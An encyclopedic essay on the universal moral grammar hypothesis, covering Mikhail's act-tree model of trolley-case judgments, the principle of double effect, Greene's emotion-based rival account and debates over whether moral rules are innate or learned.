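# Universal moral grammar and whether artificial systems can understand morality

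## Where the idea of a moral grammar comes from

Universal moral grammar is the hypothesis that all people share an innate mental starting state, from which each develops a moral grammar while growing up among others. A moral grammar is a largely unconscious system of rules, concepts and principles for judging acts. The idea is modeled on the linguist Noam Chomsky's account of how children acquire language.

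The debate involves three separate questions. The first is whether people share tacit moral rules, which they apply without being able to state them. The second is whether those rules, if they exist, are innate. People might share rules because every society teaches them, so agreement alone does not show innateness. The third is whether a machine that had the same rules would understand morality or only sort acts correctly. Having a rule, whether innate or learned, does not guarantee understanding why it is a good one.

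The third question now mostly concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. It takes in text and estimates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting the settings so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual continuation of each passage. They then usually train it further on feedback, from people or automated systems, that favours some replies over others.

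### What linguists mean by a grammar

English speakers can shorten the first "is" in "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" and say "Frank's more foolish than Joe is." They cannot shorten the second and say "Frank is more foolish than Joe's," but hardly anyone can explain why. The psychologists Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) use this example in *Reviving Rawls’s Linguistic Analogy* to introduce the linguistic ideas they want to carry over to morality.

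In linguistics, a speaker's grammar is the set of unconscious rules behind such verdicts. The same rules let her produce and understand an unlimited number of new sentences. Universal Grammar is a theory of what a child brings to learning a grammar before she has heard any language. Hauser and colleagues write that young children never contract "is" in the wrong place, even though nobody teaches them where they may contract it. They explain this by saying that hearing English triggers a principle the child starts out with, roughly that "'s" is too slight a sound to stand alone and needs another word after it.

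In the version of the theory they rely on, some principles hold in every language, while others leave a few options, the "parameters", and experience selects among them. The child has to learn the rest, such as which sound goes with which meaning. The inborn principles reduce the number of grammars a child has to consider, but they also mean that she could never acquire a language that broke them. Linguists dispute whether any endowment specific to language exists and, if it does, how much it contains.

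Competence is what a speaker knows, and performance is how she uses that knowledge on a given occasion. A tired speaker who says "than Joe's" by mistake still knows the rule. Researchers can observe only performance, so they have to infer competence from it. The legal theorist Mahlmann (2023) remarks in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* that loud techno will affect how well people do mathematics, but nobody would study techno to learn how the mind handles numbers.

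Chomsky also set two standards for theories of this kind. A grammar is descriptively adequate if it captures what the speaker knows, accepting and rejecting the same sentences she would and assigning them the structure they have for her. The rule about "'s" just given is not descriptively adequate, because it does not exclude "I wonder where Joe's today", which is wrong even though a word follows the contraction. A theory is explanatorily adequate if it also shows how a child gets from her starting state and the speech around her to that grammar rather than another that fits the same speech. Claims about innateness belong to this second standard, which is harder to meet because quite different kinds of learner could end up with the same grammar.

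### The moral counterparts

In the moral version, people judge acts instead of sentences, and they judge an act's deontic status, which is whether it is permissible, obligatory or forbidden.

| In linguistics | In the theory of moral cognition |
| --- | --- |
| Grammar | Moral grammar: the system of rules, concepts and principles that a person has acquired |
| Universal Grammar | Universal moral grammar: the innate starting state |
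| Linguistic competence | Moral competence: the moral knowledge behind a person's judgments |
| Linguistic performance | Moral performance: actual judgments, statements and conduct, which also depend on mood, interest, attention and much else |
| Descriptive adequacy | The theory states the principles that in fact produce a person's considered judgments |
| Explanatory adequacy | The theory also shows how she came to have those principles |

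The legal scholar and philosopher John Mikhail has worked out this mapping in the most detail. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, organises the subject around five questions, each with a parallel in linguistics: what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it, how they use it, how the brain implements it, and how it evolved. An answer to the first question would describe a moral grammar, and an answer to the second would describe universal moral grammar and whatever people must learn from experience. The third question covers both how people judge acts they see or hear about and how they decide what to do themselves.

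Mikhail works mainly at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level. A theorist at this level asks what problem the mind has to solve, and what mapping from inputs to outputs would solve it, before asking how neurons carry it out. Such a theory does not specify the hardware, so it does not rule out a machine that computes the same mapping. Whether that machine would understand what it was doing is a further question.

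This literature also relies heavily on a distinction between operative and express principles. Operative principles are those that actually produce a judgment, and express principles are those a person states when asked to explain or justify it. Hauser and colleagues illustrate the difference with baseball. A fielder may know that a fly ball follows a parabola, and may even be able to write down the equation, but that knowledge doesn't help him while he is running. Something else in his head gets him to the right spot, and he cannot put it into words.

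The standard moral illustration is a pair of cases that go back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. The wording of the cases varies between experiments. *Rights and Moral Cognition* (Mahlmann, 2023) outlines them, and they are spelled out below.

In the *Bystander* case, a runaway trolley will kill five people on the track if it goes on. A bystander can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead.

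In the *Footbridge* case, a runaway trolley is again heading towards five people on the track and will kill them unless it is stopped. Two people are standing on a footbridge over the track, and one of them can stop the trolley only by throwing the other into its path. The trolley would kill the person thrown, but their body would stop it and the five would live.

People tend to permit the act in Bystander and condemn the one in Footbridge. A rule that only counted lives would treat both acts the same, because in each case one person dies and five survive. Mikhail argues that people unconsciously apply two rules familiar to lawyers. One forbids intentional battery, roughly the deliberate and harmful touching of another person. The other is the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when the same harm would be wrong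 as a means to that end. In Footbridge the victim's body is the means of stopping the trolley, while in Bystander the death is a side effect of turning it, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

If he is right, people who have never heard of the principle of double effect still use it, and its absence from their explanations would be only weak evidence that they don't. He therefore recommends what he calls a "Socratic" method, in which researchers give people carefully chosen cases, many of them adapted from criminal law, torts, contracts or agency, and look for principles that would generate the pattern of answers. Linguists do much the same with sentences.

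Choosing which judgments to use as data is harder for moral theorists than for linguists. Native speakers of a dialect mostly agree on which sentences sound right, and it makes little sense to say they are all mistaken. Moral judgments are contested, and whole societies have got them badly wrong. Mahlmann asks whether the theorist should use the judgments of a misogynist racist or those of a Black Lives Matter activist. His answer is to use only considered judgments, meaning reflective, dispassionate ones undistorted by self-interest or factual error, and to prefer artificial cases to politically charged ones such as abortion. Some such filter seems unavoidable, but it also lets a theorist dismiss an awkward answer as a performance error. A claim about moral competence is therefore only as strong as the independent reasons for excluding such answers.

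### From Rawls to a research programme

Hauser and colleagues trace the spirit of the idea to Adam Smith's moral philosophy of 1759. Its modern form begins with John Rawls, who compared describing our sense of justice to describing a speaker's sense of what is grammatical in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A linguist describing that sense needs principles that go well beyond the rules the speaker could recite. Rawls suggested that linguists would learn a good deal about language in general by describing one person's sense of grammar, and that an account of one educated person's sense of justice would be a similarly good start on a theory of justice.

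Rawls claimed little about psychology. He set aside whether different people's principles are the same, and assumed for his book that they either roughly agree or divide along a few traditional lines. He also allowed people to revise their judgments in light of the principles until the two settle into what he called reflective equilibrium, whereas it would be odd for a linguist to ask speakers to revise their sense of grammar to suit a theory. According to Mahlmann, the parallel with grammar met with substantial criticism, and Rawls never developed it systematically.

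Meanwhile, in developmental psychology, Jean Piaget and later Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development largely through the reasons children give for their judgments. Hauser and colleagues compare this to asking a child why she cannot say "Where Frank's?" and treating her answer as the rule she follows.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman compared moral with linguistic knowledge in 1977. Mikhail began pursuing the idea as an empirical project in 1998, and his 2000 doctoral thesis is about Rawls's linguistic analogy. The philosopher Susan Dwyer defended her own version in 1999. Hauser's popular book *Moral Minds* (2006) and an online test that presented visitors with artificial dilemmas brought the hypothesis to a wide public. Mikhail's article followed in 2007 and his book *Elements of Moral Cognition* in 2011.

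By then the hypothesis had newer rivals than Kohlberg's theory. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt had argued that a quick, unconscious emotional response causes the moral judgment, and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards to justify it. He drew attention to "moral dumbfounding", in which adults hold firmly to a verdict that they cannot justify. That finding counts against Kohlberg's approach, but an unconscious emotion explains it as well as an unconscious rule does. Joshua Greene had proposed two systems, one emotional and one deliberative, which can conflict. Hauser and colleagues reply that all of these accounts leave out an earlier step, because some part of the mind must work out who caused what, and with what intention, before anyone can feel or reason about an event. This seems correct, but people also need that analysis to predict what others will do next, so the argument does not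 by itself establish a system devoted to morality.

These writers disagree about how much of linguistics applies to morality. On the loosest reading, the analogy is a source of questions, such as whether any brain injury damages moral competence but spares other kinds of reasoning, and whether different moral grammars are mutually incomprehensible, as Chinese and Italian are to each other's native speakers. Moral grammars don't seem to be, since people who disagree about an act can usually understand what the other side is condemning. In *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, a reply to Hauser, Young and Cushman, the philosopher Mallon (2008) agrees with them that even a weak analogy could be a valuable guide to research. Accepting this doesn't require deciding whether any moral rule is innate.

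Mikhail goes further. His programme assumes that mental representations explain moral judgments, that the system behind those judgments is partly self-contained, and that some of that system is inborn. He calls these assumptions mentalist, modular and nativist. He considers the evidence inconclusive, but says it gives "at least modest support" to an innate moral faculty that resembles the language faculty in some respects. He describes the rules as only "possibly" specific to morality. Innateness is therefore a working assumption of his programme that the evidence has yet to confirm. Hauser and colleagues state less cautiously that all humans have a moral faculty, but they are flexible about the linguistics and say that the analogy does not depend on principles and parameters in particular.

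Mahlmann makes one of the strongest claims about morality and attaches the least importance to the comparison with language. He looks for generative principles that are specific to moral cognition and uniform across the species, and treats "universal moral grammar" as a metaphor for that idea. His candidates are equality in matters of justice, concern for the well-being of others, and respect for people as ends in themselves, whereas Mikhail begins with rules about battery and side effects. Both men explain Footbridge by the use of a person as a means, but their lists are still far from a single agreed grammar.

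Almost everyone in this debate accepts that something is innate. Mahlmann points out that even those who believe children learn every norm from scratch must credit them with an inborn ability to learn, and he cites the observation that household pets grow up amid the same culture without becoming moral beings. Pets do not learn chess either, so the observation does not show that children have a specifically moral ability that pets lack. The two camps disagree about whether children begin with something specific to right and wrong, or only with general powers of learning and an interest in what other people are trying to do.

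## How a moral grammar would compute a verdict

Someone who has never heard of the Footbridge case can judge it as soon as she reads it, and she could still judge it if the trolley were a runaway truck and the footbridge a balcony. She cannot have memorised the answers, because there is no limit to the number of such cases people could invent. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail bases what he calls the argument for moral grammar on properties of moral judgment such as this ability to judge new cases. A finite mind that can judge an unlimited range of new acts must contain some procedure for producing verdicts. He takes this procedure to be a moral grammar, which generates mental representations and relates them to one another.

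The argument also depends on how little information the stories contain. The Footbridge story never uses the words "means", "side effect" or "battery", yet these features seem to separate it from Bystander. Readers must infer these features, and they do so without noticing. On a slide for the University of Pennsylvania Law School's *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), Mikhail quoted one of his participants, who had written, "I don't know why I chose differently in the second scenario."

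It is hard to deny that the mind adds structure to a story before it reaches a verdict. But the argument leaves open what form the procedure takes, and it has no bearing on whether the procedure is innate. Mikhail's more distinctive contribution is a detailed proposal for how the procedure works.

### From a story to an act tree

A person throws a switch by moving her arm, turns a trolley by throwing the switch, and kills a man by turning the trolley. An act tree is a diagram of such a series. Each node is an act under one description, labeled with a time, and lines connect it to the further acts the agent performs by doing it. The tree is Mikhail's version of a structural description, a mental representation of an act that marks its parts, causes, intended means, end and side effects.

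*Elements of Moral Cognition* (Mikhail 2011) defines two relations that can hold between nodes. Roughly, one act K-generates another (K for knowledge) when the agent does the second by doing the first and knows that she will. It I-generates the other (I for intention) when she also intends the second act, as her end or as a means to it. In Bystander, throwing the switch I-generates the rescue of the five but only K-generates the death of the one.

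Mikhail supplies "conversion rules" for turning the words a reader sees into such a tree. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (Demont, 2013) goes through the rules in order before criticising them. They apply to Bystander as follows.

1. The reader picks out the relevant descriptions of what happens and puts the events in order of time. The bystander throws the switch, the trolley changes track, and later it reaches the man.
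2. She works out what causes what. Turning the trolley keeps it away from the five and also sends it into the one.
3. She labels the effects. A death is a bad effect, and preventing a death is a good one.
4. She assigns intentions. She presumes that the agent means well, so the good effect becomes the end and the bad effect becomes a side effect. Whatever lies on the causal path to the end becomes a means.
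5. She compares the tree with definitions of wrongs such as battery and homicide, and marks the nodes that fit them.

Demont objects to the presumption of good intentions. He argues that it implies anyone who pursues evil must have a defective instinct, whereas the law distinguishes wrongdoers from people with a cognitive defect. Demont seems to mistake a default assumption for a claim about human nature. An observer can presume that a bystander means well, then drop that presumption on learning that the bystander hated the man on the side track. The model still needs a rule for when to drop the presumption.

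He also argues that no computational theory could capture a rational person's moral knowledge, because no mechanical test can determine in advance whether a computation will finish, while a rational person knows that she will reach a verdict. This argument misuses a theorem, which shows only that no single test works for every possible program. Many particular programs provably finish, including one that goes once through a finite list of nodes.

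Demont's complaint about the last step is stronger. Labeling a death as bad only describes what happens, and it doesn't follow that anyone must not cause it. The "ought" comes from the definition of battery, which Mikhail takes from the law. The model therefore shows how someone who already has the concept of a wrong could apply it to a new case, but not how they acquired the concept. Demont finds it hard to imagine what would verify that a small child tacitly grasps a lawyer's definition of battery.

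### The rules that apply to the tree

In this system, an act is permissible unless a rule forbids it, and obligatory if a rule forbids leaving it undone. The two prohibitions that matter for trolley cases are against battery and homicide (roughly, killing a person).

Mikhail has revised his definition of battery. For his early trolley experiments he used a formula from the American legal scholar William Prosser, on which battery is contact with a person that is neither permitted nor privileged. Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, judges this incomplete and lists five elements of harmful battery:

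- a voluntary act
- an intention to bring about harmful or offensive contact
- a harmful contact that results
- the absence of consent
- the absence of a privilege, which is a recognised justification such as self-defence

The first element explains why a bystander who leaves the switch alone commits no battery, even though five people die. Lawyers treat act, intention and contact as the prima facie case, which is enough to make the act wrong unless the agent has a defence, such as consent or privilege. Mikhail suggests that some other animals may be able to represent the prima facie case, but that perhaps only humans can represent the defences.

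The principle of double effect works like one of these defences. In Mikhail's model it forbids nothing, and only lifts a prohibition that would otherwise apply. His wording, which appears in Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, concerns otherwise prohibited acts that have both good and bad effects. Such an act may be permissible if it meets four conditions:

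- The agent does not directly intend the prohibited act itself, such as the battery or the homicide.
- She directly intends the good effects and does not directly intend the bad ones.
- The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
- No morally preferable alternative is available.

An agent directly intends her means as well as her end, so Mikhail does not need a separate condition that the good effect must not come about by means of the bad one. Catholic moral theologians state that condition separately. The traditional versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* include it and also require that the act be good or at least indifferent in itself.

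Someone who meets only the conditions about intention has no defence. The encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. She may intend only to relieve the pain and merely foresee the death, but the relief does not come close to outweighing the death.

### Bystander and Footbridge, node by node

Mikhail's slides give a full tree for each case. In the table below, t(0) is the moment when the agent flips the switch or throws the man, and m, n, o and p are unspecified lengths of time before or after it.

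| Place in the tree | Bystander | Footbridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means | Throwing the switch, t(0) | Touching the man, t(−m): battery |
| Means | Turning the trolley, t(+n) | Throwing the man, t(0): battery |
| Means | | Causing the trolley to hit the man, t(+n): battery |
| End | Preventing the trolley from killing the five, t(+n) | Preventing the trolley from killing the five, t(+n+o) |
| Side effects | Causing the trolley to hit the man, t(+n+o): battery | |
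| Side effects | Homicide, t(+n+o+p) | Homicide, t(+n+p) |

In Bystander, the five are safe at t(+n), as soon as the trolley turns, and the trolley hits the man on the side track only later. A cause cannot come after its effect, so hitting him cannot save them, and the battery and the homicide both fall on a branch that does not lead to the agent's end. "Battery" here must include contact that the agent foresees but does not intend, a looser use of the word than most people would expect.

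The defence is then available. The bystander intends neither prohibited act, and the only effect she intends is the good one. Five lives outweigh one. She has no better option. If she could reach a brake, this last condition would fail and turning the trolley would be wrong. The model's verdict is that she may throw the switch.

In Footbridge, the contact comes before the rescue and brings it about. The agent grabs the man, throws him, and causes the trolley to hit him. Each of these acts is a battery that she intends as a means to the rescue. The defence fails at its first condition, so the rest of it, including the number of lives saved, doesn't matter. The prohibition therefore stands, and the act is impermissible.

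The homicide in Footbridge is a side effect, because the impact with the man's body stops the trolley and his death a moment later does not help save the five. In Mikhail's derivation, the act is wrong because the agent uses battery as a means, and the killing alone could be defended as it is in Bystander. Most people would not explain the verdict this way, but Mikhail never claimed that the operative principles would be the ones people state.

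### A side track that loops back

Now suppose the side track loops back to the main track on the far side of the five people. If the side track were empty, the trolley would go around the loop and kill them from the other direction. But one man is on the loop, and his body is heavy enough to stop the trolley.

The same steps give a new tree. The bystander throws the switch at t(0) and turns the trolley at t(+n), as before. At t(+n+o) she causes the trolley to hit the man, which is battery, and the five are safe only after that. The battery is now on the path that leads to the end, instead of on a side branch. The defence therefore fails as it does in Footbridge, and the model's verdict is that she may not throw the switch.

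People have been far more divided over looped tracks than over Footbridge. Many feel that a few yards of rail beyond the man cannot turn a permissible act into a wrong one. The model represents battery as a means in only one way, so it classifies the two cases together. A defender of the model could reply that Footbridge involves three intended batteries and the loop only one, but none of the rules above depends on the number of batteries or allows degrees of prohibition. The defender could also attribute some of the answers to performance, but would need an independent reason for doing so.

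The tree is also open to doubt. Turning the trolley immediately stops it from approaching the five from the front, which removes the original danger. One reader might count that as the rescue and place the collision on a side branch, where it happens to remove a second danger created by the turn. Another might count the five as saved only when the trolley stops. The conversion rules do not settle which reader is right. If people do build different trees, their disagreement fits the model quite well. But a theorist would have to find out which tree someone had built without looking at that person's verdict, because otherwise the theorist could choose the tree to fit the verdict.

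### How finely to describe an intention

The loop is one instance of a wider difficulty. Fitzpatrick objects that Mikhail stipulates which acts and effects the agent intends and which she foresees. The definitions of K-generation and I-generation state what follows once someone has drawn that distinction, but they don't explain how people draw it.

The distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it is hard to draw. On one plausible account, which Fitzpatrick adapts from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an agent intends the expected consequences that explain why she acts. The person on the footbridge wants the man to be in front of the trolley and to stop it. She doesn't need him to be hurt, and would be glad if he got up and walked away. By this standard she merely foresees the harm, and double effect would excuse her just as it excuses the bystander. If people drew the distinction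 this way, their condemnation of Footbridge would be evidence against the hypothesis that they apply double effect.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the natural response is that the harm is too close to what she intends for her to say she didn't intend it. One could make this precise by treating throwing the man in front of the trolley and harming him as a single act under two descriptions. But turning the trolley and killing the man on the side track are also a single act under two descriptions, so this doesn't distinguish the two cases.

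William Fitzpatrick distinguishes what constitutes a harm from what only causes one. Given what trolleys do to people, stopping one with your body constitutes being hurt, whereas turning a trolley only causes someone further along to be hurt. Lawrence Masek counts an effect as intended if the agent believes it is part of the causal sequence that will achieve her end. Warren Quinn replaces the question of whether the agent intends harm with whether she deliberately involves the victim in something to further her purpose through that involvement, knowing it will harm him. The bystander who turns the trolley passes Quinn's test, since her plan would work equally well if the side track were empty.

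The table shows how each account sorts the cases, with the looped track added. "Yes" means that double effect would not excuse the agent.

| The test | Bystander | Footbridge | Looped track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The harm helps to explain why she acts (adapted from Bennett) | No | No | No |
| Her act and the harming are the same act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What she intends constitutes the harm (William Fitzpatrick) | No | Yes | Yes |
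| She believes the harm is in the sequence leading to her end (Masek) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her plan depends on involving the victim (Quinn) | No | Yes | Yes |

All three accounts of intention that distinguish Bystander from Footbridge imply that the bystander at the looped track acts wrongly, so adopting any of them does not remove the difficulty that the loop case poses for the model.

Mikhail's use of battery softens the problem of closeness. The person on the footbridge can deny that she intends the man's death or injury, but she can hardly deny that she intends the trolley to make contact with him, and intending offensive contact is enough for battery. This makes his rule similar to Quinn's, which Fitzpatrick considers the version best supported by experiments. It may also help with an objection to Quinn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade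 to shield others uses a person's body as a means, yet people admire him. On Mikhail's definition he commits no battery, because the only person he uses is himself, and he has consented.

The model assigns intentions first and derives the verdict from them, but people may sometimes do the reverse. The psychologist Joshua Knobe found that people are readier to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an agent who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Anyone inclined to say that she intends his death, but that the bystander who turns the trolley to save five people does not intend the death that results, is letting the verdict shape the description.

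Fitzpatrick replies that influence can run in both directions, and that what people say about intentions may come from a different process than the unconscious one in the model. He may be right, but if people's explicit statements about intention are no guide to their unconscious judgments, researchers lose the most direct way of checking the tree.

### Whether the mind needs stored rules

A mind could sort acts the way Mikhail's rules do without containing those rules. A thermostat with a bimetal strip switches the heating on below a certain temperature, though it contains no written instruction to do so. Similarly, people might treat battery as a means differently from battery as a side effect because of how they have come to feel about many kinds of act.

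*The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) discusses research suggesting that people acquire their intuitions through sophisticated learning mechanisms. In model-free learning, for example, a learner values a kind of action by how well it has turned out before, rather than working out the consequences each time. Pushing people has mostly gone badly and throwing switches has not. This difference would make the thought of pushing someone feel wrong in a way that the thought of throwing a switch does not, even without a principle of double effect.

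It is hard to specify which kind of action people would have to have learned to avoid. According to Fitzpatrick, most studies find that people still tend to condemn Footbridge when the agent presses a button to drop the man onto the track, though less strongly than when the agent pushes him. A learned aversion to pushing would explain why people condemn the push more strongly, but not why they object to the button. To explain both, people would need to have learned to attach a bad value to something like using a person to block a danger. They would then be sorting acts by their means, and the learning account would agree with Mikhail's about what the mind computes but differ about how.

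He can accept that because he works at Marr's computational level. He could less easily accept a learner whose aversions matched no compact set of rules. People divide evenly over the looped track, which gives some support to that possibility.

Greene, in *The rise of moral cognition*, also doubts that moral thinking involves any distinctive mental processes. He compares morality to the category of vehicles. A motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawn mower than a sailboat, but motorcycles and sailboats are both vehicles because of their function. If he is right, the model's temporal, causal and intentional steps are ordinary tools for understanding events, and only the labelling of effects and the definitions of wrongs could belong to a specifically moral grammar.

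### Emotion as the source of the verdict

Greene explains the trolley cases with a dual-process theory. One process consists of fast, automatic emotional responses, and the other is slow, deliberate reasoning, which tends to weigh harms and benefits. He compares them to a camera's automatic settings and manual mode. The thought of throwing a man off a bridge triggers an emotional response that usually overrides the reasoning that five deaths are worse than one. The thought of throwing a switch triggers little or no such response, so the reasoning prevails.

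Greene also applies this to moral philosophy. He holds that emotion drives characteristically deontological judgments, which treat an act as wrong even when it would have the better outcome. His *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* opens with a passage in which Kant declares a sexual practice obviously contrary to duty, then admits that a rational proof is not easy to produce.

Greene proposed that an act sets off the alarm if it could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm, the harm falls on a particular person or group, and the harm does not result from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. He called dilemmas involving such acts "personal". When he and his colleagues scanned people's brains in 2001, personal dilemmas produced more activity than "impersonal" ones in several regions associated with emotion, including the amygdala and the medial prefrontal cortex.

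Mikhail (2011), in *Emotion, Neuroscience, and Law*, went back to the dilemmas that Greene's team had used. Of the 25 personal dilemmas, 22 describe what a lawyer would classify as purposeful battery, intentional homicide or both. Two more involve rape, and the last involves a negligent failure to rescue someone. Only five of the 19 impersonal dilemmas contain a battery, and only one of these is purposeful. The others involve matters such as fraud, theft, insider trading, tax evasion and vaccination policy. Greene's team had therefore compared brain responses to violent crimes with responses to mostly non-violent wrongs and policy choices. Violent crimes are predictably more upsetting, so the result does not settle whether the upset produces the verdict.

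Mikhail also argues, as Hauser and colleagues do, that the mind must analyse an act before it can have feelings about it. Greene's three features presuppose such an analysis. To apply them, someone has to work out, for instance, whether the agent is deflecting a threat or creating one, and Greene's theory does not explain how people do so. Mikhail concludes that unconscious computations, which classify an act as battery or murder, drive the judgment, and that the emotion follows. Greene has acknowledged part of the point, calling it an interesting psychological problem "to understand the mechanism that parses events in these contexts" (quoted in Fitzpatrick).

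Greene's and Mikhail's theories predict different responses to the looped track case. The harm to the man on the loop results from deflecting an existing threat, so the case is impersonal by Greene's criteria, and his theory predicts that people will be willing to throw the switch. Mikhail's rules predict that they will refuse. Respondents are divided, which is a problem for both theories.

Mikhail's reply does not fully support his conclusion. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) summarises the moral grammarians' inference that, because this analysis comes before the emotion, moral judgment must lead to emotion and not the reverse. The premise is true, but the conclusion also requires that the analysis already include a moral judgment. A mind could work out that the agent uses the man's body to stop the trolley without yet judging the act, then recoil, and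 condemn the act because it recoils. It would build the same tree as Mikhail's model up to the point where the model marks nodes as wrongs, but its verdict would come from emotion rather than from deontic rules.

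## Whether moral rules could be learned without innate help

Mikhail's model describes how someone with a moral grammar reaches a verdict, and it would work just as well if she had learned every rule. He argues for innateness separately, from the poverty of the moral stimulus, where "stimulus" means whatever reaches a learner from outside. He argues that children's moral experience is too limited to explain what they come to know, so they must have had some innate help.

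Martin (2012) points out in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* that this argument depends on the earlier argument that people share a moral grammar. If they do not, nobody needs to explain how children acquire it.

### What children know and what adults tell them

Mikhail's argument has three premises:

1. Even young children have complex and abstract moral knowledge.
2. Adults do not teach them most of it.
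3. No known process of learning, such as imitation or the gradual absorption of a society's norms, would take children from the evidence they get to the knowledge they have.

He concludes that some of the knowledge may be innate. This is an inference to the best explanation, so a better theory of learning could overturn it even if the first two premises are true.

Mikhail defends the first premise in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), a reply to the philosopher Chandra Sripada. Mikhail thinks even young children know something like a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, tort, contract and agency. He thinks critics instead imagine children learning simple commands, such as to share toys and not to hit. Whether preschoolers know such theories is a question for experiments.

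Some of Mikhail's opponents accept the second premise. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of conversations between parents and young children, which found that parents rarely give explicit moral instruction and that when they do, it is mostly "no!" or "don't!" Adults also seldom list the cases that a rule doesn't cover. They may tell a child not to push her brother off the sofa without saying whether she must catch him if he slips.

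Susan Dwyer's 1999 version of the argument concerns the distinction between moral wrongs, such as hitting, and breaches of convention, such as wearing pajamas to school. Children begin to draw this moral/conventional distinction between the ages of two and three. Dwyer argued that parents do not explain it, that they punish both kinds of misbehaviour, and that they raise children in very different ways. Yet children all over the world seem to end up with it.

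Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, considers this the right kind of argument for a nativist to make but thinks it fails. Parents treat the two kinds of misbehaviour differently, tending to respond to moral offences by asserting their power and appealing to rights, and to breaches of custom by reasoning and appealing to social order. Other children also teach the difference, since a child who wears pajamas to school gets teased, while one who starts fights makes enemies. But the evidence about parents comes from families with three-year-olds, and Prinz only presumes that the difference in treatment starts earlier, so it doesn't show that children are taught the difference before they know it.

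A nativist can also ask how children extend what they learn to acts they have never seen anyone commit, such as axe murder or embezzlement. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to harm others, and that children can apply this formula to new cases. But a child who applied it literally would think dentists do wrong when they hurt their patients. Mikhail's examples of what people know without instruction include the duty to rescue, the ban on unreasonable risks and the principle of double effect, none of which follows from "don't harm others". Prinz challenges nativists to name a generalisation that children reliably make on too little evidence, and says he knows of none.

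The most direct test would be to raise a child without any moral guidance, which would be unethical. The closest case is that of Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799, having apparently grown up alone. The physician Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard took charge of him, and one day, after Victor had done his lessons well, suddenly dragged him towards the dark closet where he had once been confined. Victor had always submitted to punishments he deserved, but this time he fought and bit. Itard took this as proof that the boy had a sense of justice. Prinz replies that Itard had already spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing, and that even a rat may react violently when punishment replaces an expected reward.

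### Shared principles with local settings

If children were born with a complete moral grammar, moral disagreement between societies would be hard to explain. Dwyer (2006) addresses this problem in *How good is the linguistic analogy?* by borrowing the idea of parameters from linguistics, such as whether prepositions go before or after nouns. Dwyer proposes that innate moral principles likewise leave certain parameters open, and that the child's environment sets them, giving her her own "moral idiolect".

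Such a principle might take the form "don't harm x, unless P", which Prinz uses to illustrate a related theory. A culture fills in whom x covers (for example, family, neighbours, all people or cows) and which exceptions P allows, such as revenge, deterrence or sport.

Dwyer's proposal predicts that moralities will differ, but only within a fixed set. Ten independent two-way settings, for example, would allow 1,024 moral grammars, and no child could acquire a morality outside that set. Dwyer adds that the proposal does not entail relativism, because explaining how two people came to disagree leaves open whether one of them is wrong.

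Prinz objects that moral variation doesn't look like the setting of innate parameters. He compares parameters to the sex of the blue-headed wrasse, a fish that lives in harems. When the male leader dies, the largest female becomes male, so there are two settings and the environment selects between them. Societies, by contrast, have countless rules about suffering and countless ways of arranging a hierarchy, so a moral parameter would seem to accept almost any value.

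A nativist could give up the idea of innate moral parameters and compare morality to birdsong instead. Starlings copy the songs of many other birds, so their songs are open-ended, but they learn them with a mechanism that evolved for learning songs. The nativist would keep an innate moral faculty but lose Dwyer's most testable prediction, that some moralities are impossible. Testing that prediction would require a list of the parameters and their settings.

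### Morality as a by-product

Both sides agree that children have some innate equipment, but they disagree about what it is for. According to Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, contemporary nativism is mostly about learning mechanisms that serve one domain and have innate structure and content. Prinz similarly counts a trait as innate only if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons, which have no musical faculty, to play toy pianos by using their general ability to learn what earns a reward.

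Prinz thinks people acquire morality in a similar way, as a by-product of capacities that serve other purposes. A child hits someone, her parents get angry or withdraw affection, and she comes to feel bad about hitting. She already dislikes seeing others in distress, which makes the lesson easier. As she gets better at imagining other points of view, she becomes angry on behalf of victims she has no connection with. She can also have emotions about emotions, so she comes to disapprove of people who hurt others and feel no guilt. Innate social habits, such as returning favours, become moral once people blame themselves and others for lapses. Every society needs to stop its members from harming one another and can draw on these capacities, so Prinz expects every society to develop a morality, just as every society has religion.

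He calls these suggestions sketchy and speculative. They could explain why children come to care about rules, but they do less to explain the precise judgments that impress Mikhail. A child can learn from her parents' anger that she did something wrong, but not which feature of the act made it wrong.

### Children who learn in a prepared environment

The philosopher Kim Sterelny concedes more to the nativists. In *Moral nativism* (2010), he agrees that normative thinking develops reliably and is probably an adaptation, meaning that natural selection favoured it. But he attributes this reliability to how adults organise the environment in which children learn. For example, a parent who makes two children take turns with a toy gives them practice in fairness long before they could define it.

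Sterelny's essay for the National Humanities Center, *The Evolved Apprentice* (2010), argues more broadly that ordinary social life requires a lot of information. People who have made a social blunder nearly always realise it from others' posture, expression, tone of voice and shifts in the conversation, even though everyone is too polite to mention it. Almost everyone acquires such skills, so the fact that nearly all children learn something complicated does not show that they knew it already. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and argues that each generation passes on rules and also creates in the next the mental processes that grasp them.

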